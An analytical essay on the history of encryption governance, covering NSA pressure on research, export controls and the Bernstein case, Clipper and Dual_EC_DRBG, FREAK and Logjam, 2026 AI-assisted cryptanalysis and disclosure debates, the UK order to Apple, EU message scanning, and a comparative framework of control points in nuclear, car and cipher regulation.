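In 1976 Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. Each person has two linked keys, one to give away and one to keep. Anyone can use the first to scramble a message, but only the owner of the second can read it, so two people who have never met can communicate privately. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) treat this as the end of the government's practical monopoly on cryptography in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, a history from the think tank New America.

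The NSA tried to slow such research. In 1977 one of its employees wrote to an engineering society that papers at a coming conference might break the arms export rules. The following year the government put secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one from a professor in Wisconsin, and withdrew them after protests. As Foley points out, the NSA had no equivalent of the statute that let the government restrict what nuclear weapons researchers published. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, complained publicly that the government had too little power over cryptologic work done outside government. By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that the existing rules were unconstitutional when applied to publications.

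Inman had more success by asking researchers to cooperate. A study group of more than twenty people from universities, industry and government agreed, with one dissent, that researchers could voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them. By 1982 researchers had submitted twenty-five papers, without incident. No really damaging paper seems to have come up, so this record is little evidence of how the system would have handled one.

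In 1984, President Reagan gave the NSA a role in protecting sensitive but unclassified computer systems. Businesses and civil libertarians objected to a spy agency doing that job, and in the Computer Security Act of 1987 Congress gave it to the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST would write the security standards for unclassified federal systems, drawing on the NSA's technical advice.

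The law moved authority to NIST, but the mathematicians still worked at the NSA. In 1989 the two agencies signed an agreement that gave the NSA a large role in NIST's work, and critics thought it undid much of what Congress had intended. Four years later the government proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access and a cipher designed by the NSA.

### How export rules shaped products

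An export control is a legal requirement to get permission before giving foreigners goods, software or information. Until 1996 the State Department licensed most encryption as a munition, and the NSA advised on what could safely be exported. In 1992 software publishers negotiated faster export approval for products with keys of 40 bits or less, though banks could often get stronger encryption.

The 40-bit limit was low even then. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used idle computers at several institutions to decrypt a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days.

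American companies could sell strong encryption at home and weak encryption abroad, sell weak encryption everywhere, or stay out of foreign markets. Netscape made two versions, and Americans who wanted the strong one had to declare that they were entitled to it. Later export browsers contained both kinds of encryption but used the strong kind only when a website presented a special certificate, which went mainly to banks. The software itself therefore enforced a rule about who could use strong encryption. The government also applied export controls to products designed to accept someone else's encryption, so companies couldn't avoid the limit by letting foreign customers add their own.

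Export controls did not stop foreign firms from building strong encryption products, because DES was a published standard that they could implement and sell. A Defense Department official told Congress in 1982 that he didn't want to kill the goose that laid the golden eggs, only to keep the eggs out of the wrong hands. Foley responds that foreign producers developed their own products.

In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Exporters now dealt with a department that also promoted trade, but the security agencies still reviewed applications, and Clinton's order gave the Justice Department a say as well. According to Kehl and colleagues, the administration at first let companies export stronger encryption, with longer keys, if they agreed to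 keep copies of the keys for the government to request.

### Bernstein's lawsuit

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written a short program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into a cipher. The export rules did not restrict hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint and can't be reversed. In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish Snuffle, and officials told him it was a munition.

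Bernstein sued in 1995. His lawyers argued that source code, the form in which people write programs, is a language programmers use to express ideas to one another. They said that a rule making him get permission before publishing was therefore a prior restraint on speech, which American courts almost never allow. The government answered that it was regulating what the code did, because a computer could turn it into a working cipher, whatever ideas it also conveyed.

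The government's own rules were hard to reconcile with that position. In 1994 it let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a textbook containing printed source code for ciphers, but not a disk containing the same code. The Commerce Department kept the exemption for print when it took over the controls. In 1997 volunteers in Europe used this exemption to rebuild PGP, an American email encryption program, by scanning thousands of printed pages.

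A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein against the State Department's rules in 1996 and against Commerce's in 1997. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one. The full court withdrew that opinion in September so that more judges could rehear the case, and then the government changed the rules. A judge finally dismissed the suit in 2003. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but he didn't get a binding precedent from the Ninth Circuit. (Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, did hold in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.)

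### Why the government relaxed the controls

The White House announced in September 1999 that it would drop nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption, whatever the key length. The rule followed in January 2000. A company had to submit a retail product for one technical review and could then sell it almost anywhere except a few embargoed countries. People could post publicly available source code online if they notified the government. Other encryption products still generally needed a license if the buyer was a foreign government.

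Kehl and colleagues give much of the credit to a coalition of companies, privacy groups and technical experts who argued that the controls hurt the economy and privacy while achieving little. New America belongs to the same movement, so it has some reason to stress what campaigning can do. But the campaigners had won the argument over Clipper in 1994, and export limits remained in place for more than five years afterwards.

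Foley emphasizes that the government could not restrict ideas, so foreign companies could always catch up. That explains why the controls worked badly, but it was as true in 1982 as in 1999, so it doesn't explain what changed. More money was at stake by 1999. Experts in the mid-1990s projected billions of dollars in lost sales, and the web then gave millions of ordinary customers a reason to want encryption. By 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls.

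The terms of the 2000 rule are better evidence than anyone's recollections. The rule freed retail products, as industry had asked. It also freed public source code, which helped software companies much less but removed Bernstein's main grievance while the case was still before the appeals court. This suggests that the government's lawyers were worried about losing. The technical review kept officials informed about what American companies were selling.

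That last provision fits another explanation, that the NSA could give way because it had other ways around encryption. Documents that the contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed that the agency had worked to get around encryption, partly by weakening products and standards such as the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Foley writes that the agency swapped public lobbying for "shadier technology." The leaks are good evidence of what the NSA did after it lost the policy fight, but weaker evidence of why the White House gave in, since most of the methods they describe date from later years.

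On balance, commercial pressure probably decided that the controls would go, and the lawsuit explains why the new rule treated source code so generously.

### The competition for a new standard

By 1997 DES was too weak, and after Clipper few cryptographers would have trusted a replacement that the NSA had designed in secret. NIST held an open competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). NIST asked for ciphers that supported keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, published the fifteen entries that met its requirements in 1998, and invited everyone to attack them. Entrants had a strong motive to break one another's designs. Cryptographers in the audience found an attack on Magenta, one of the entries, at the conference where its designers presented it.

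Ten of the fifteen candidates came at least partly from outside the United States. NIST cut the field to five in 1999. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, even though the US government had earlier tried to keep strong ciphers from foreigners.

The NSA advised NIST during the competition, as the 1987 act provided, but the arguments for and against each finalist were public, so nobody had to rely on the agency's judgment. In 2003 the government approved AES for its own classified information, including top-secret information if the key was 192 or 256 bits long. If the NSA had known of a serious flaw in AES, it would have been taking a large risk with American secrets.

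This is the best case in the history of ciphers for institutional separation. NIST, a civilian body, set the standard on technical grounds, and by then the government had largely stopped using key length to decide who could have which ciphers. It is less clear that separation would have worked if the export limits had stayed, because NIST would have been writing a standard with a minimum key of 128 bits while the Commerce Department restricted exports of ciphers with keys close to that length.

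### FREAK and Logjam

Browsers and websites that use encryption begin by agreeing on a method. In the 1990s the designers of the web's encryption protocol included deliberately weak "export-grade" methods, so that an export browser could still connect to an American site. For exchanging keys these methods relied on public-key ciphers with 512-bit numbers. (Such numbers have to be much longer than the keys in the table above, because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts. Researchers publicly factored a 512-bit number of this kind in 1999.)

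After 2000 hardly anyone needed the weak methods, but many programmers left them in their software. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening request to ask for export-grade encryption. The site would reply with a weak key, and because of a programming error many browsers accepted it even though they had asked for a strong one. The attacker could then break that key with about $100 of rented computing. Sites often reused the same weak key for a long time, so breaking it once could expose many connections.

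Logjam, which researchers disclosed that May, had a similar effect on a different method of agreeing keys. The flaw was in the protocol itself, because the site's signature didn't cover the choice of method, so the browser couldn't detect a change to it. Most of the vulnerable sites also used the same 512-bit prime number. After about a week of heavy computing on that number, an attacker could break each connection that used it in around a minute.

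The researchers scanned the web and found that 36.7 percent of sites with browser-trusted certificates were open to FREAK and 3.4 percent to Logjam. Among the million most popular domains, 8.4 percent were open to Logjam. These figures include every site found to accept the weak methods, whether or not anyone had attacked it. An attacker also had to be on the network between the site and its visitor. The researchers demonstrated FREAK on the NSA's own public website.

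Regulators had repealed the limit, but their rule only allowed companies to use strong encryption and did not require anyone to remove the weak kind. For fifteen years, nobody was specifically responsible for removing it, and engineers kept it because removing an old option can cut off customers who still rely on it. As a result, a restriction aimed at foreigners in the 1990s put Americans at risk in 2015.

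### Whether strong encryption protected privacy

Kehl and colleagues argue that the relaxation made online banking, electronic medical records and much of the internet economy possible, and that it protected people's privacy. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, was more critical in a 2024 talk, *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*. She argued that encryption made people willing to shop and bank online, but Congress passed no general privacy law to go with it. Encryption kept outsiders from reading data on its way to a company but didn't limit what the company did with it. On this view, relaxing the controls helped businesses that depend on collecting personal information.

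Bernstein disputed the link between the two in a blog post later that year. His reply has considerable merit. Advertisers can follow people across websites whether or not the connections are encrypted, and companies built large files on consumers long before the web. If the export limits had stayed, the same companies would probably have collected the same data, and thieves and foreign governments could have read more of it. Strong encryption also lets Signal keep the content of messages from its own servers.

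Whittaker's argument is stronger as a point about what the campaigners left undone. They won control over who could read a message in transit, but rules on what the recipient could do with it would have had to come from a legislature.

### Weaknesses found by AI

The government had mostly left cipher research alone since 2000, and in July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two attacks that one of its models had helped to find. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the full cipher. Cryptographers attack such reduced versions to measure the full cipher's security margin. Neither attack threatened any system in use.

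On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to NIST's post-quantum standards, newer ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum ciphers faster (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

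The companies have a reasonable case for holding back. People who find a flaw in software commonly tell the maker and wait for a repair before they publish. A mathematical weakness takes longer to fix because everyone has to replace the cipher. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organizations will be slower. The NSA also sensibly wants systems to be able to change ciphers easily, but the old cipher has to be removed when the new one is added, as FREAK showed.

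Withholding findings also has drawbacks. Because nobody would name the affected standards, rumors spread that common ciphers had been broken and that banks were days from disaster, according to Johnson's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026). Some people also confused the secret findings with separate papers Anthropic had published days earlier on the mathematics behind some post-quantum ciphers. Outsiders also can't check a result they haven't seen. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), written after the July announcement, the cryptographer Matthew Green explained that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. A subtle speedup is harder to verify, and even a computer-checked proof depends on experts confirming that the theorem means what it is supposed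 to mean.

The NSA is part of the government that heard first, and it again has two interests. It wants American systems to move to safer ciphers, but it could also use a secret weakness against foreign systems that have not moved. Nothing public suggests that it is doing so. But DES is the precedent, where a method of attack stayed out of the open literature at the NSA's request until other people rediscovered it.

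The agency has gone beyond asking for discretion about results. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked the leading companies to pause this kind of research, partly for fear that China would steal it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused the research, according to Reuters' sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026). The NSA is also considering security clearances for AI industry workers who do sensitive cryptographic work, a first look at significant findings, and limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers with AI. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

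Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, accepts caution about disclosure but not a slowdown in discovery. She argues that people trust ciphers because researchers have attacked them openly for decades, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay in one country (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). The joint statement cites her on this point. A day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more accommodating, saying on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds.

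The protection a pause offers depends on how far ahead the American companies are. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind. If those figures are right and Chinese researchers are looking for the same weaknesses, the pause has already used up most of the lead. A short delay while the most important systems change ciphers could still be worthwhile, but an open-ended one would leave American defenders knowing less than their opponents.

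The NSA has a better control point than it had in 1977, when mathematicians at many universities needed little more than paper and could publish as they liked. The most capable AI models now belong to a few companies that need the government's goodwill. If the proposals become binding rules, the arguments from Bernstein's case will probably return to court, at least over publication. But a company that agrees to a private request has no reason to sue, and its researchers may have no rule to challenge. The government could classify discoveries made by the company's foreign cryptographers and forbid them to read their own work.

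## Government access built into encryption products

Export limits gave foreigners weak encryption but left Americans, including criminals, free to use any cipher. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed giving everyone strong encryption that still let the police read the data with a court order. Specialists call this exceptional access, a built-in way for a government to read encrypted data without the user's key.

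### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. According to Matt Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it instead.

The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, an 80-bit cipher that the NSA kept secret. For each call the two phones agreed on a fresh session key. Each chip also sent a 128-bit "law enforcement access field," and the chip at the other end would not decrypt anything until it received a valid one. The field held:

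- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the session key, encrypted with a key unique to that chip (80 bits)
- a checksum tying the field to that call (16 bits)

The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all compatible chips shared. To listen to a call, the police would record it, decrypt the field with the family key and read the serial number. They would then take that number to two escrow agencies, each of which held one share of the chip's unique key. The police needed both shares to reconstruct the key, because one share alone revealed nothing. They could then use the chip's key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call.

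Each chip had a unique key that stayed the same for every call. Once the police had that key, they would have been technically able to decrypt the phone's other calls too, and only official procedures would have limited them to the dates the court order covered.

Clipper was voluntary, but the government promoted it by buying a large number of AT&T's Clipper phones, at more than $1,000 each, and by letting manufacturers export Clipper products freely while other strong encryption needed a license. In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that a user could forge a valid-looking access field by trying about 65,000 values, and then use Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, without leaving the police a usable key.

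### Why key escrow failed

That flaw let users escape surveillance but didn't expose their messages to eavesdroppers, and the NSA could have made forgery far harder with a longer checksum. Critics had a more basic objection that no repair could resolve: criminals had little reason to choose encryption that the government had announced it could read.

Clipper also added the cost of special hardware just as ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt in software. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with it. Many people also distrusted Clipper because its cipher was secret and came from a spy agency, and because the government held the keys. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, warned the Senate in 1996 that voters sometimes elect very bad people, who could use such a system to watch everyone who opposed them.

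Jarvis and Martin argue in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that lost foreign sales mattered most. They interviewed eleven people from government, industry and campaign groups. Most gave great weight to the industry's warning that foreigners would not buy encryption products if the US government could read the encrypted data. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor." Richard George of the NSA disagreed and credited public anger about privacy and the court rulings against export controls. The interviews took place more than twenty years later, and some of the people who credited the lobbying had taken part in it.

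Their study explains why the wider escrow policy, which outlasted the Clipper chip, ended. Cost and distrust are probably enough to explain why the chip sold badly. In 1996 the administration tried to meet both objections by letting private companies hold the keys, and offered easier exports in return. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to develop such products, though it is unclear how many intended to deliver them. The next year the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. After that, the administration had difficulty answering the concern that companies would lose foreign customers.

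The industry's claim may still have been exaggerated. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel when Clipper appeared, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at it. He suggested that keys for products sold in Turkey could have stayed in Turkey, under Turkish court orders. That might have satisfied the Turkish government, but Turkish dissidents would have had good reason to avoid those products.

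### Dual_EC_DRBG

Clipper's access mechanism was public knowledge. Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard for generating random numbers, probably contained a hidden one.

Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys. It usually calculates them from a secret internal number, the state, and anyone who learns the state can predict the keys. Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply such a point by a whole number, but there is no known practical way to work backward from the result to the number. If the current state is s, then:

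Output = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits

Next state = x(sP)

Here x( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. They can take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits to recover the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and x(sP) is the next state. They can then predict every later output. Someone who doesn't know d can't use the output this way.

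The NSA designed Dual_EC_DRBG and never showed how it had chosen the points. Two employees of the Canadian company Certicom described the trick in a 2005 patent application as a possible form of key escrow. NIST still approved the generator in 2006 as one of four it recommended, although it was much slower than the others. Two Microsoft researchers demonstrated the problem publicly in 2007, but NIST left the standard in place. The security company RSA had made the generator the default in a widely used software library. Reuters later reported that RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA to do so, though RSA denied knowingly weakening its product.

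In September 2013 the New York Times reported that documents from Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The newspaper did not release the documents, as Jarvis and Martin point out, and nobody has publicly produced the number d. NIST advised against using the generator that month and dropped it from its recommendations in April 2014.

Someone else appears to have exploited the same design. Juniper Networks used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with a different point Q. In 2015 the company disclosed that intruders had tampered with its code, and outside researchers found that the intruders had replaced Q with their own point in 2012. Changing this one constant probably let them read traffic that the firewalls were supposed to protect, without having to add a back door.

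The episode damaged NIST more than an ordinary mistake would have, because the agency was supposed to keep the NSA from controlling civilian standards. In 2014 a panel of outside advisers told NIST to hire more cryptographers and to be ready to reject the NSA's advice. Some suspicion lasted, and in 2022 Daniel Bernstein, who had challenged the export rules in the 1990s, sued NIST for records of the NSA's part in its post-quantum standards. But cryptographers around the world had submitted 82 proposals for those standards, so they had not abandoned the agency. They seem to have trusted an open competition more than NIST's assurances.

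### The argument of *Keys Under Doormats*

*Keys Under Doormats*, published in 2015 by fifteen computer scientists including Blaze and Whitfield Diffie, argues that exceptional access would weaken security for everyone. Several of them had written a similar report on key escrow in 1997.

Building government access into encryption products requires someone to keep keys that open many people's data, which would give thieves and foreign spies one very valuable place to attack. Intruders have already attacked wiretapping systems. In 2004 and 2005, they used the interception equipment built into Vodafone's Greek network to tap about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, American officials said that hackers linked to China had broken into US phone companies and copied some of the data that police had sought under court orders.

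**Government access conflicts with good engineering practice.** Modern messaging apps use a key briefly and then delete it, so a thief who steals a phone's keys today can't read last year's messages. If the police must be able to read old messages, someone has to keep a way to decrypt them.

**Building in government access makes systems more complicated.** Each added function can interact badly with the others, and engineers can't invite outsiders to test a function that must stay secret. The Clipper chip's access field failed its first serious outside test, and export-grade encryption later made the FREAK and Logjam attacks possible.

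**Other governments will demand the same access.** A company that can read messages for the FBI can also read them for the government of any other country where it has staff or sales, and would find it hard to justify refusing the others.

These premises make a strong case that access adds risk, but they don't establish how much. Software companies already guard comparable keys. Anyone who stole the key Apple uses to approve iPhone updates could try to send malicious software to a billion people, and Apple has protected it well enough. Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, proposed in 2018 that phone makers guard access keys in the same way and use them only on a phone that the police physically hold. Critics replied that a company approves updates rarely and with few staff, while it would have to answer thousands of police requests a year. That difference is real, but requiring physical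 possession would at least rule out secret remote surveillance.

### What investigators lose

The police argument starts from the fact that a judge can authorize a search of someone's home, car or mail. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a British government spokesperson who said the online world should be no different, and that elected governments and judges should make such decisions, not technology companies. A company that adopts end-to-end encryption, where only the people in a conversation have the keys, does make a decision about policing for millions of people who never voted on it.

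Some of the evidence lost to encryption can't be obtained any other way. A wiretap on an encrypted app yields scrambled data, and if the messages delete themselves, seizing the phone later won't help. When a locked phone belongs to a murder victim, the owner can't unlock it for the police. Encryption can also keep a case from starting, because a company that can't read its customers' files can't compare them with known images of child sexual abuse and report matches. Such reports sometimes expose an abuser whom nobody suspected.

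It is hard to tell how often this happens. The FBI said it had failed to open nearly 7,800 phones in the 2017 fiscal year, then admitted it had counted many of them more than once. The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI and supported Clipper, told Jarvis and Martin that the bureau had little trouble with encryption in the 1990s. Baker thinks the harm the NSA predicted is only now happening.

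Investigators can instead use metadata, which shows who contacted whom, when and often from where. It can map a criminal gang but rarely proves what its members agreed to do. India goes further by requiring large messaging services to be able to identify a message's first sender under an official order, without revealing the message's content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

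The police can also break into devices, a practice known as lawful hacking. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, but dropped the case after a third party reportedly found a way in. In 2020 French police planted software on EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and by 2023 Europol counted 6,558 arrests from the operation. Hacking a single phone is slow and expensive, which helps limit the practice to serious cases but means small police departments can do little of it. Hacking also gives governments a reason to hide software flaws instead of reporting them. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, used a leaked NSA tool to exploit a flaw that the agency had kept secret for its own use.

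### Britain's order to Apple

In February 2025 news organizations reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read iCloud data. The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that stores the keys for backups, photos and most other iCloud files only on the user's devices. Apple stopped offering it to new British users that month. The first order reportedly covered customers in other countries, and American officials objected. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain later narrowed its demand to British users and that Apple went back to court.

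The UK government had refused to confirm that any order existed. On November 19, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, confirmed in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that Apple had received a "technical capability notice." According to *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judges said "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice. They did not publish it or decide whether it was lawful. The parties are aiming for a hearing on its lawfulness in the first half of 2027.

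According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), Apple's challenge concerns whether the law gives ministers any power to regulate the security services a company offers. New British customers still can't turn the setting on. Those who already have it will eventually have to turn it off, though Apple had reportedly set no deadline by November 19. Apple says it has never built a back door. But by withdrawing the setting, it kept the keys to British customers' backups, so the government may have got much of what it wanted without a new access mechanism.

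### Europe's proposals on scanning messages

Since 2022, the European Union has argued over a proposed law against child sexual abuse. Opponents call the proposal "Chat Control." The European Commission's original version could have required companies to scan encrypted messages. One way to do that is client-side scanning, in which the phone checks a message before encrypting it. To check an image, the phone compares a short fingerprint of it with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images.

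The main attraction of client-side scanning is that it leaves the cipher intact. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection group, says the technology for matching known images is effective and preserves privacy. Critics of scanning include cryptographers who argued in a 2021 paper that it amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. A phone's owner can't easily check which images are on the list the software searches for, and a government could add pictures that have nothing to do with abuse. Searching for new images or for adults grooming children is harder, because the software has to classify content instead of matching it to known images. If it checked a billion messages a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would flag 100,000 innocent messages daily.

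A temporary regulation allows companies to scan voluntarily until April 3, 2028, but excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. The permanent law remains unsettled. By June 2026, negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from it too, but national governments still wanted to make voluntary scanning permanent, while the European Parliament wanted only mandatory searches of specific suspects, with a judge's approval.

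On December 1, a leaked document revealed that Ireland, which holds the rotating presidency of the governments' council, had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). Nearly 600 security and privacy researchers signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to a campaigner's account, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Member states' ambassadors discussed the law on December 2, and negotiators hope to finish on December 8. If they fail, the temporary regulation stays in force.

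### What a cipher can enforce

A cipher can check whether a reader has the right key, but not whether a judge signed a warrant or whether the judge was honest. The Clipper chip's designers therefore built in the ability to listen and left officials to apply the rule about when to use it. Any successor would have to do the same, because no cipher design can enforce the whole rule.

Companies can build government access into encryption products, and it can last. By default, Apple holds the keys to most iCloud backups, partly so that it can help customers who lose their passwords, and it can hand over data under a legal order. This is close to what the Clinton administration called "key recovery" in 1996. It carries some of the risks that *Keys Under Doormats* describes, and many people accept them for the convenience. Governments have found it much harder to impose access on people who don't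 want it, since those people can often switch to another product.

Clipper's failure is therefore weak evidence against exceptional access in general. A better design could have avoided its secret cipher, costly hardware and short checksum, but not the danger of concentrated keys or demands from other governments. Those problems are smallest for a locked phone that the police already hold, and a careful scheme might be worth its risks there. They are much larger for live messages and for scanning everyone's phones, and no proposal so far has dealt with them convincingly in those cases.

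Cipher designers can't hand the decision about government access to another institution and carry on as before. Leaving access out makes police work harder, while building it in means the designers do part of that work themselves.

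## What the nuclear, car and cipher cases have in common

Institutional separation has worked best for cars with human drivers. Engineers improved brakes and steering columns while legislatures and police dealt with speeding, and neither group had to do much of the other's work. Separation worked fairly well for nuclear material that governments had declared to inspectors. It worked badly for ciphers while the US government limited exports to control who could have strong ones, because the limit weakened the same property that made a cipher safe.

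Five differences between the fields could explain this:

- whether the technology has a control point
- whether outsiders can tell permitted uses from forbidden ones
- whether they can identify the user
- whether engineers can define safety without knowing the purpose of use
- whether some body is able to govern use

### Control points and generality

A control point is a scarce input, facility or intermediary through which someone can observe or refuse a use of a technology. People who want that use must have no good way around the control point, and some institution must have the legal authority and practical means to act there. A control point for one use may not be one for another. A fuel supplier can stop a power station that has no other source of fuel, but not a weapons program with its own mine and centrifuges.

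*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is an influential account of such points in the world economy. Many networks grow unevenly, and a few hubs end up with most of the connections. A government that has jurisdiction over a hub and suitable institutions at home can gather information from what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut its adversaries out (the "chokepoint effect"). Nuclear inspection resembles the first effect, and refusing to export reactor fuel is an example of the second.

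Farrell limits the idea to cases where the target has no good alternative. In an interview with Japan SPOTLIGHT (2023), he pointed out that if Australia stopped selling coal to China, China would pay more and buy it elsewhere. A global bank that loses access to the system for clearing dollar payments has no comparable substitute.

Norrlof (2025) argues that governments undermine this power by using it, because the dependence they exploit will eventually collapse and leave everyone worse off. Two of the histories partly fit this argument. American conditions on nuclear fuel became harder to impose once the Soviet Union offered enriched uranium without them, and foreign firms built the strong encryption products that American firms could not export. But dependence can last a long time when a technology is hard to reproduce. A competent programmer can write a cipher from a published standard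 fairly quickly, whereas few states have ever built enrichment plants. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* (2016), Acton counted only fifteen states with enrichment plants, reprocessing plants or both, seven decades after the first ones.

Generality is the range of purposes a product can serve without modification. It doesn't measure how many people own the product or how much harm it can do. A dual-use product needs only one civilian and one military purpose, or one beneficial and one harmful purpose, so it can still have low generality. Highly enriched uranium is an example, since it has few uses besides reactor fuel and weapons.

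A product's generality doesn't determine whether it has a control point, and all four combinations exist:

| | Few purposes | Many purposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Control point** | Enriched uranium | Cars |
| **No control point** | Centrifuge blueprints | Ciphers |

Enriched uranium is scarce and has few uses. Cars are common and have many uses, but owners register them, drivers need licenses, and police can see them on public roads. Centrifuge blueprints have little use beyond separating isotopes, but A. Q. Khan's network copied and sold them. Anyone can copy a cipher, and it looks the same whether a bank or a drug dealer is using it.

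The two properties are still likely to be related in practice, because a product with many purposes attracts many makers, which gives buyers more alternatives to any one maker.

### Telling uses apart

In 2023, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe proposed in *Dual Use Deception* that two properties of a dual-use technology strongly affect whether governments manage to sign arms control treaties on it.

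The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they could convert it. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely.

The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. This depends partly on how much each additional unit costs. High integration makes close inspection dangerous for the country that allows it. An inspector checking a drone factory for armed drones might also learn the weak points of other military drones, or the design of a valuable commercial power system. Vaynman and Volpe adapted the concept from economic research on "general-purpose technologies." It resembles generality, but covers a whole technology in all its versions rather than a single unmodified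 product.

On this theory, agreement should be easiest when a technology has few uses and outsiders can tell them apart. It should be hardest in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone," where the technology is widespread and its uses look alike. Warships were widely used but easy to recognize by their guns and armor, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors.

Nuclear technology has the opposite combination. A plant that makes reactor fuel can look just like one that makes bomb material. But nuclear plants are mostly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so a government can admit inspectors without exposing much else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they mentioned no security risk beyond the nuclear program.

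Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. They coded 23 episodes as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it, five as neutral and none as counting against it. This may mean that the theory is very good or that the coding was generous. For example, they count motor vehicles as strong support because vehicles are in the dead zone and no treaty limits them. But the data set records no attempt to negotiate a treaty, so there may be none simply because nobody wanted one.

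The episodes in which a technology changed are more persuasive. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

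The opposite happened with satellites. As spacecraft became better at docking with satellites, it became harder to tell whether one had come to repair a satellite or destroy it, and three rounds of talks on antisatellite weapons failed. Relations between the two governments also changed over these years, so the technology doesn't fully explain the outcomes.

The theory doesn't transfer directly to traffic law, because whether outsiders can tell uses apart depends on which use the rule forbids. An army truck may look much like a delivery truck, which matters to a rival government counting army trucks but not to a police officer checking whether the truck ran a red light. Police can measure a car's speed from the roadside, but they can't see why the driver is making the trip.

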